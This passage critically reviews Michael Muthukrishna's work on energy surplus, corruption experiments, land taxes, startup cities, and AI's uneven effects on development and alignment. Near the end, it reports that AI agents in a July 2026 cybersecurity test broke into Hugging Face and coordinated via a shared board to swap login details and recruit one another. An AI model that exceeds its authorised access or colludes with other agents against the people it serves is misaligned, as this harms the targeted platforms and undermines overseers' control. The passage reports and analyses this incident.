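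AIPT's critical review, *‘Theory of Everyone’ is paradoxically narrow-minded*, quotes the book's boldest version of this claim, that "every major civilization has been crushed by a falling energy ceiling". Testing it would require measuring energy surplus without relying on knowledge of which civilisations fell, and looking for societies that lost their surplus but did not collapse. Brian Padden, a physics teacher who enjoyed the book, objected in Religion & Liberty's *An Energetic Theory for the Future of Humanity* that Muthukrishna never tries to show that the four laws are necessary or sufficient, and does not compare them with rival theories. Padden also doubted that energy could explain literature or fashion. Lionel Page of the University of Queensland was more favourable in his 2024 *Review of ‘A theory of everyone’ by Michael Muthukrishna*, where he welcomed the attempt to join the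 natural and social sciences in one account.

Calling the laws lenses answers part of Padden's objection, since it leaves room for other lenses, but it also weakens the claim. Muthukrishna told Carroll that "theories only become theories if you can write them down", meaning as mathematics. Dual inheritance theory meets that standard, but he states the law of cooperation without specifying how far the surplus must fall before a country divides, or how large the resulting groups would be. He told Times Higher Education that he wanted readers to see the links between the laws for themselves, so that they would not have to trust isolated studies. That is a reasonable response to the replication crisis, but a connected story can be persuasive and wrong, which is why the 2019 paper called for predictions.

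In a 2024 blog review of *A Theory of Everyone*, Bayesian Investor complained that the part of the book that does contain a theory is clearer in Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. If so, the book's main addition is its energy argument, and much of its contribution depends on whether that argument's numbers are right.

### Has the surplus shrunk?

Muthukrishna measures surplus by energy return on investment (EROI), the energy obtained divided by the energy used to obtain it. He says in both the Carroll interview and the Sydney lecture that one barrel of oil was enough to find another 1,000 in 1919, 100 by about 1950, and five by about 2010.

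The decline in the ratio looks larger than the resulting decline in surplus energy. If *R* is the return, the share of energy left for everything else is 1 − 1/*R*.

| Year | Barrels found per barrel spent | Share left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| About 1950 | 100 | 99% |
| About 2010 | 5 | 80% |

The ratio fell by a factor of 200, but the surplus from each barrel found fell by only a fifth. Explorers in 2010 could have provided the 1919 surplus by finding 25 per cent more oil. Further declines would reduce the surplus much more, because at a return of two, half the energy goes on finding the next supply. The figures cover only the discovery of oil, not other energy sources such as coal, gas, rivers and sunlight. They also leave out the energy needed to pump and refine the oil, so the true surplus is smaller.

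The series therefore cannot support his stronger claim that surplus energy per person has shrunk since the 1970s, because the surplus depends on how much energy of every kind people produce. He himself puts the energy sector at about 5 per cent of the economy, which he calls "great" because it leaves the rest for other things. He also says shrinking surplus is why Americans since about the 1970s have had only an even chance of doing better than their parents. Robert Antonucci, a listener who commented on the Carroll interview, objected that average American income had kept growing while the median flattened, because wealth had become more concentrated. If he is right, the problem was how Americans divided the gains, and more energy would not by itself solve it.

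Muthukrishna also uses EROI to compare energy sources. He favours nuclear power, whose return he finds far better than that of wind. Bayesian Investor agreed that energy should be abundant but called this comparison misleading. A power station needs land, labour, materials and time as well as energy. Counting all of these inputs, the reviewer thought solar probably a slightly better investment than nuclear for the next decade. Muthukrishna thinks price is only a proxy, distorted by other influences, while EROI measures what a society physically has left. EROI is worth watching over decades, because no society can run on sources that return less energy than they use, but cost still matters when choosing between two sources that both return a large surplus. Muthukrishna is also less opposed to solar than the criticism suggests. In Sydney he called it "great" for a country like Australia, provided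 that engineers solve the storage problem.

### Corruption as cooperation

Muthukrishna has better evidence on how small-scale cooperation can undermine the larger kind. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) argues that corruption is usually cooperation at the wrong scale. A leader who gives a daughter a government contract is helping family. A manager who hires a friend is returning favours, and a bribe is a deal between two people. Biologists have good explanations for such behaviour. Under Hamilton's rule, for example, genes for helping a relative spread when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the relative's benefit and *c* the helper's cost. The formula does not include losses to everyone else. For a parent and child *r* is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

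On this view, honest government among strangers is what needs explaining. Muthukrishna argues that good laws are not enough, noting that Liberia borrowed much from the United States, including the model for its flag, but did not become as successful. He thinks institutions rest on "invisible cultural pillars", such as the belief that the law applies to everyone.

He had tested part of this with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Henrich in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017). The experiment uses the public goods game, a standard model of problems such as paying tax. In his example, ten players receive $10 each and may put any of it into a pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $30. But if one player contributes nothing while the other nine give everything,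 that player ends up with $37, the original $10 plus $27 from the pool. Contributions therefore tend to fall as the game goes on. A leader with the power to fine free-riders can keep contributions high.

The team then let players offer the leader bribes in points, though the instructions never used the word "bribe". For each player, the leader could accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing. The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played in groups of four to seven, with a new, randomly chosen leader each round. Each point in the pool gave every player 0.3 points in the condition the team called poor economic potential and 0.6 in the one it called rich. Each tax point used for punishment took one point from the punished player under a weak leader and three under a strong one.

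The leader can gain more from bribes than from contributions to the pool. Suppose that five players each have 4 points to give, and the pool returns 0.3 points to each of the six group members for every point contributed. If the players contribute all their points, the leader receives 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. If they give them all to the leader as bribes, the leader receives 20. The group as a whole gets 36 points from the contributions but only 20 from the bribes.

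When bribery was possible, average contributions fell by 25 per cent, or 1.4 of the 10 points each player received per round. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones. A leader's power sustains cooperation when the leader is honest, but it also helps a corrupt leader extract payments.

The team tested two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, players saw what the leader gave to the pool. Under full transparency, they also saw every contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader responded. The table shows changes in contributions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely contributions varied.

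| Setting | Allowing bribery | Adding partial transparency | Adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 (no clear change) |
| Poor, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 (no clear change) | +0.47 |
| Rich, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 (weak evidence) | +0.24 |
| Rich, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency worked in three of the four settings, and under strong leaders in the poor setting it recovered most of the loss from bribery. The backfiring in the paper's title comes from partial transparency under weak leaders in the poor setting. Muthukrishna argues that transparency lets people see what others do, so if most leaders contribute little and cannot punish anyone, players learn that contributing is foolish. He adds that outside the experiment, people may simply learn the going price of a bribe. The explanation is plausible, but the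 harmful effect was small and came from a setting with only 71 participants. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the effect of transparency depends on the setting than that transparency often does harm.

The team also forced leaders to put all their points into the pool, to imitate Singapore's practice of linking ministers' pay to the economy. The team treated those results as unclear because, in such small groups, the leader's compulsory contribution makes up much of the pool.

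Leaders in the game who had lived in more corrupt countries were somewhat more likely to accept bribes, while those whose family heritage was in such countries were less likely to. The researchers suggest that the first group had absorbed local norms and that the second, mostly Canadian-born, may have been reacting against a stereotype. They had predicted that growing up in a more corrupt society might make people more willing to take bribes, but their explanation of the heritage effect is more speculative.

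The experiment does not support the book's claim that scarcity itself pushes people towards smaller-scale deals. Bribery reduced contributions at least as much in the rich setting as in the poor one, although poor groups had contributed less to begin with, so their contributions had less room to fall. The experiment also did not show a difference between the settings in leaders' willingness to accept bribes. A better test would let a group get used to a large surplus and then take it away. Muthukrishna makes a different point about poverty, that the same corruption hurts a poor city more. It may leave a rich city with 20 new schools instead of 25, but a poor one with one instead of three.

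### Energy, land and new cities

The book's first remedy is more energy, from nuclear fission now, fusion if engineers can achieve it, and solar and hydroelectric power where geography suits them. Muthukrishna rejects degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should deliberately shrink their economies. When Carroll asked why a society could not settle at a comfortable level and share what it had, Muthukrishna answered that it would lose to any rival that wanted a little more, as a population of restrained animals loses to a greedy mutant. But states can also agree to limit competition, and his own theory is about how people learn to cooperate on larger scales. He needs to show why an agreement to limit growth would fail when other agreements succeed.

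He proposes an "umbrella" model for immigration, which combines selective admission with a lot of help in settling. AIPT objected that this does little to address mass migration caused by climate change. In the Carroll interview he said that governments should build schools and hospitals before newcomers arrive so that existing residents do not lose out, but a society whose surplus is already shrinking would struggle to pay for them.

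His main answer to inequality is a tax on the value of land, excluding buildings. He distinguishes people who create wealth, such as founders of useful companies, from people who appropriate it, such as landowners who collect rent without adding anything. Taxing income discourages work, but taxing land cannot reduce the amount of land. He thinks inheritance taxes would be good too, but the rich avoid them or move their money abroad. Gover (2024), an anthropology student at Oxford who liked the book, found the land tax useful but criticised Muthukrishna's defence of billionaires for ignoring the exploitation behind some fortunes. Muthukrishna's distinction doesn't fully answer this criticism, because the same company can both create and appropriate wealth.

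In Sydney he suggested that a land tax of 6 per cent could allow a country to drop its income and sales taxes. This would be harder than current land prices suggest, because the tax would lower them. A plot that earns $5,000 a year is worth about $100,000 to a buyer who wants a 5 per cent return. With a 6 per cent annual tax, the same buyer would pay only about $45,000, and the tax would raise about $2,700 a year instead of $6,000. A listener to the Carroll interview raised a different problem, that owners of wild land might have to develop it to pay the tax.

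He accepts that no country will rewrite its tax code overnight, so he wants to test such ideas in "startup cities", new or newly independent cities that are free to set their own rules. He points to Hong Kong's role in China's development, and to American states, which can copy one another's successful laws. He thinks people are bad at designing institutions and hopes to find good ones by trial and selection. He told the UNSW audience that he was "involved in a new city in Zanzibar". The book also suggests "programmable politics", in which members of an online organisation vote on rules that software then enforces. Muthukrishna admitted in Sydney that this idea was "a little out there". AIPT asked who would be responsible when such an organisation caused harm, and Bayesian Investor thought the idea underdeveloped.

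AIPT also cited Sidewalk Toronto, a smart-city project that Google's parent company, Alphabet, abandoned after it had raised worries about surveillance and governance. Muthukrishna's method allows for many failures, so this one does not refute it. He calls Silicon Valley a "graveyard of failure" and regards that as the source of its success. By the same reasoning, Hong Kong and Singapore cannot show how often new cities succeed, because they are the survivors. A failed city can also do more harm than a failed start-up, whose investors lose money, because residents can lose their homes and livelihoods.

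## What does he do and say about artificial intelligence?

Muthukrishna's view of AI follows from his view of human intelligence. He told Carroll that understanding ChatGPT means looking at the software, not the processor, and he thinks the same is true of people. In Clearer Thinking's *Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, he cited a puzzle that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria put to people in Uzbekistan: where it snows, the bears are white, and it snows in Novaya Zemlya, so what colour are the bears there? People who had been to school said white, but people without schooling said they weren't sure or mentioned a brown bear they had once seen. Greenberg suggested that the people without schooling didn't accept the premise. Muthukrishna agreed that they were unused to hypotheticals, and said that people have to learn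 to think this way.

If people learn methods of reasoning from their culture, a machine trained on that culture's writings might learn some of them too. In the same interview, Muthukrishna described genes, culture and individual experience as three learning systems with different delays. In *A Theory of Everyone*, he adds AI to them. A passage quoted in AIPT's review calls machine learning "the missing line of information" and describes it as a combination of cultural and individual learning. This fits how developers build language models. The training text is cultural because people wrote it, and the model learns from it by predicting the next word, comparing the prediction with the actual text and adjusting, which resembles trial and error. The model can also find patterns across far more text than anyone could read.

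Other researchers treat AI as part of culture, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reviews their arguments. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which also summarise and reorganise what people know, and lose some of it in the process. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues think that machines can also create new cultural traits. The usual example is "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move, which it had learned by playing against itself. This supports Muthukrishna's description, since copying people would probably not have produced the move.

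AI could still make people's own ideas less varied. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that generative AI favours common phrases and ideas over rare ones, and that people who rely on it may therefore become more alike, which would slow cumulative culture. In the earlier example of Henrich's equation for the collective brain, with *α* = 4 and *β* = 1, a group of 100 learners gained about 1.2 a generation. If AI reduces variety so that *β* falls to 0.75, the group loses about 0.1. If AI also makes people better learners, so that *α* falls to 3, the group gains about 0.9. Nobody has yet measured both effects in a real society.

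### The Next Great Divergence

Muthukrishna's largest work on AI is about which countries will benefit from it. On 2 December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published *The Next Great Divergence*, a report on Asia and the Pacific. LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) names him as the UNDP report's principal author. He and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development also wrote a study of AI in farming, health, education and transport, one of nine in UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence Background Papers* (2025).

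Muthukrishna compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in an article for the Brookings Institution, republished as UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). The title refers to the Industrial Revolution. In 1800 most countries were poor, with life expectancy below 40 and almost no income gap between regions. By 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. In a social media thread, Muthukrishna attributed their lead to technology, access to energy, and supporting culture and institutions. Parts of Asia began to catch up only in the 1980s and 1990s. He thinks AI is changing the world much faster than the steam engine did, and that countries without the right foundations may become "renters rather than owners of the future".

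AI has spread differently from steam power, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot. UNDP counted 1.2 billion users after three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. But in many low-income countries only close to 5 per cent of people use AI tools, compared with two in three in some rich economies.

The report follows AI's effects through three channels. The table draws on slides by Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for the region, in *The Next Great Divergence*.

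| Channel | Possible gains | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI tutors, disease screening without specialists, earlier flood warnings | People without digital IDs lose access to welfare; surveillance grows |
| Economy | At least 2 percentage points more growth a year; productivity gains of 3–5% in finance | Gains below 1% in agriculture; job losses in call centres and routine office work |
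| Governance | Faster services, better planning, more ways for remote communities to be heard | Decisions that citizens cannot understand or appeal against; reliance on foreign systems that governments cannot audit |

Muthukrishna's article attributes AI's unequal effects to two gaps between countries. The capability gap is the difference in their ability to use AI. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, yet China accounts for nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents. The vulnerability gap is the difference in countries' exposure to harm and their means of coping with it. For example, a rich country can pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs, while a poorer one may not have the money.

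A gap in growth would compound. Suppose two economies of equal size would each grow by 4 per cent a year without AI, and only one gets the extra 2 points. It would be about a fifth larger than the other after ten years and about 60 per cent larger after 25. The extra 2 points are a forecast, though, and Schellekens notes huge uncertainty about the size of AI's effect on productivity.

Some of the evidence on jobs is also more limited than it first appears. The article reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5 per cent. According to the slides, this result comes from American data and should be treated with caution, although Schellekens thinks the pattern holds more widely. UNDP says women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's, but the figures are 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's, so most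 jobs held by either sex fall outside the high-exposure group.

### Development traps and the phased plan

In his thread Muthukrishna lists four "AI development traps":

- dependence on foreign models and cloud computing;
- automation without productivity;
- pilot projects that never grow, or cannot grow without continuing foreign investment;
- too little ability to govern or adapt the systems.

Automation that doesn't raise productivity is the least obvious. If a bank replaces 100 clerks with a chatbot that costs as much and serves customers no better, the clerks lose their wages and the country produces no more than before.

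UNDP's advice comes in three phases. In the first 12 months, governments should expand access to electricity, the internet and devices, begin AI literacy training and update their rules for buying AI. Over one to two years, they should invest in computing power and set up bodies to govern data. Over three to five years, they should extend the pilots that worked, find lasting funding and refine regulation. Countries with little capacity should begin with tools that work offline or on basic phones, while the most advanced should share models and expertise. Muthukrishna also wants neighbouring countries to pool resources, for instance through a shared AI research cloud for members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states.

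The timetable for the first phase looks optimistic. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and the bank's programme to connect 300 million people there runs until 2030. Governments can start such work within a year, but few of the poorest could finish it in that time.

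### Will AI help poorer countries catch up?

The World Bank is more hopeful than UNDP. It thinks AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve power supplies, connectivity, skills and institutions. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2 per cent in rich ones. It also estimates that AI could make 16.2 per cent of jobs much more productive in low- and middle-income countries, and 18.7 per cent in rich ones. On these figures, poorer countries could gain nearly as much and lose less, which weakens the case for a vulnerability gap in employment. UNDP could reply that a worker who loses a job in a poor country has less to fall back on.

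The bank also disagrees with Muthukrishna about renting AI. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the concentration of AI in a few companies makes other countries dependent, but points out that those countries can customise existing models without spending billions to build their own. This is a good answer to Muthukrishna as long as a country can change suppliers, but it works less well once a health service has built its records around one company's system.

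Access is still very unequal. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are offline and that low-income countries account for under 1 per cent of ChatGPT use. Even equal access might not be enough. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that countries have narrowed gaps in schooling and capital more readily than gaps in productivity. They estimated that a country in the lowest productivity group would take about 65 years to leave it if its human capital, meaning people's education and skills, was below a certain level, and about 25 years if it was above. These estimates are based on associations in past data, so they cannot show that better schooling would cut the wait by 40 years. Imam and Temple think AI could help such countries if it makes learning cheaper,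 or widen the gap if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms.

Both sides therefore expect the result to depend on skills and institutions, and they differ mostly about what happens if governments do little. The report's subtitle is "Why AI May Widen Inequality Between Countries", but Muthukrishna went further in his thread, writing that without deliberate policy choices AI "will drive another Great Divergence". The evidence supports "may" rather than "will", because AI use is growing quickly in some developing countries and it is too early to know how much their productivity will rise.

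### One Laptop per Child and Plan Ceibal

In *AI Can Revolutionise Education but Technology Is Not Enough*, Muthukrishna, Dai and colleagues (2025) discuss One Laptop per Child, an earlier programme to give cheap laptops to children in poorer countries. They call it a failure and blame three mistakes: treating technology as the solution, neglecting infrastructure and support for teachers, and not adapting the programme to local conditions.

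Uruguay's Plan Ceibal, which also gave laptops to pupils, was the exception. It combined the laptops with teacher training and institutional reform, according to LSE's *AI in education* (2025). The paper also praises Estonia's Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into schools. In his interview with Greenberg, Muthukrishna said Estonia also succeeded partly because its schools and municipalities have a lot of freedom to experiment, and because they share what they learn.

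He applied the lesson to AI at the UNDP launch, asking for "people first and technology alongside" (UNDP, *Experts call for people-first AI strategies*, 2025). The comparison is useful because Uruguay started from a similar idea and got a better result. But Uruguay also differs in size, wealth and existing schools from many other countries that received laptops, and a few national cases cannot show how much of the difference in results came from training teachers. AI tutors may also need less help from teachers than laptops did, since they can explain a lesson and answer questions. A trial could test the paper's claim directly by giving some schools an AI tutor alone and others the same tutor with teacher training.

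### Human cooperation as a model for AI

At NYU, Muthukrishna has turned to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and in line with human values. He works on this with Sydney Levine, who studies how people make moral judgements and also works part-time at Google DeepMind. Their NYU job notice starts from the claim that human societies have already solved an extraordinary version of "the multi-agent alignment problem" by getting millions or even billions of people to cooperate and enforce shared norms.

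Levine and Muthukrishna hope to carry over both the norms and institutions that cultural evolution produced and the mental mechanisms behind moral judgement. The notice lists three such mechanisms: following rules, judging outcomes and bargaining. Suppose two AI assistants are each trying to book a doctor's last appointment for their user. They could follow a rule and give it to whoever asked first, judge the outcomes and give it to the sicker patient, or bargain, so that one user gives way in return for an earlier appointment next week.

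The researchers plan to build computer simulations in which agents that hold the values of different users must coordinate, negotiate and settle conflicts. They also want to develop ways for an agent to learn its user's values much as people learn values from one another. With other models, they would track moral consensus over longer periods and study how human values and AI agents might change each other. The post was due to begin in the summer of 2026, and the two do not appear to have published any joint results yet.

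An obvious objection is that AI agents lack much of what holds human groups together. Muthukrishna himself listed kinship, reciprocity, reputation and institutions in the Greenberg interview. Returning favours pays only if

*w* × *b* > *c*,

where *w* is the chance of meeting again, *b* the benefit of receiving a favour and *c* the cost of doing one. If a favour costs 1 and is worth 3, the chance of another meeting must be above one third. An agent that completes one task and shuts down has no next meeting to lose. Reputation works badly if an operator can copy an agent or give it a new name. People also depend on one another for food, safety and raising children, and agents do not.

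Engineers could supply some of what is missing by giving agents lasting identities, public records of their conduct, and deposits that they lose if they break an agreement. They can also shape an agent's goals in training more directly than any society can shape its members' goals. But the more of this engineers have to build, the less they can learn from human history about whether it will work.

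Recent events suggest a different worry, that agents may cooperate too well with one another. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes how they used a shared message board to exchange discoveries and login details and coordinate complex operations. An early agent passed on its findings along with a mistaken idea of how the test was scored. A later one reasoned that it should use the board to recruit others and allocate tasks. The paper treats this as cultural transmission.

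Muthukrishna's theory of corruption fits this case well, because the agents helped one another at the expense of the people they were meant to serve. Better reciprocity and reputation among agents could therefore make the problem worse. In his theory, societies reduce corruption by weakening smaller-scale ties, for instance by preventing officials from working for their own tribes. For AI, this might mean limiting which agents can communicate or rotating them between teams. Levine and Muthukrishna's simulations could test such measures.

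Muthukrishna does not appear to have published a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, such as humans permanently losing control. At the UNDP launch, Schellekens, not Muthukrishna, mentioned existential risk, as one extreme in a debate that needed "more balance and more evidence". In his article, Muthukrishna complains that arguments about what AI is distract from where it lands and who benefits. This is a point about priorities and doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

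### Whose values do language models have?

At the same launch, the technology reporter Katie Silver worried that countries were importing AI models trained in the West that did not fit their cultures. Henrich's group, without Muthukrishna, published an early study of this problem. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari, Henrich and colleagues, compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions with those of people around the world. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people from WEIRD societies, and the similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased (a correlation of −0.70).

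*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), by Yan Tao and colleagues, later found a similar bias. The answers of five OpenAI models were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. All five models have since been replaced, so the results do not show how large the bias is today.

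### Companies and organisations

The question matters for Muthukrishna's role as an adviser to Electric Twin, a start-up that sells simulated audiences. Its customers question AI models of a group of people instead of surveying the group itself. If a model leans towards WEIRD answers, a simulated survey of Egyptians may be less accurate than one of Americans. His expertise is relevant to that problem, but the role also gives him a professional interest in the success of simulated respondents. He is also on the board of Besample, which recruits real research participants outside the West.

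He has also advised companies on innovation. In the Greenberg interview he described a framework called COMPASS, which he had recently used with Uber. It applies the idea of the collective brain to management, with advice such as borrowing ideas from neighbouring industries and rewarding people who share what they know. As a warning, he cites Enron, the American energy company, which ranked its employees and dismissed those at the bottom. He thinks this discouraged employees from helping one another.

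LSE lists him as founder of the London School of Artificial Intelligence, the Center for Human Progress and LSE Culturalytik. He is a fellow of the Charter Cities Institute, which fits his interest in startup cities. He also sits on the boards of the One Pencil Project, Attain and the International Behavioural Public Policy Association.
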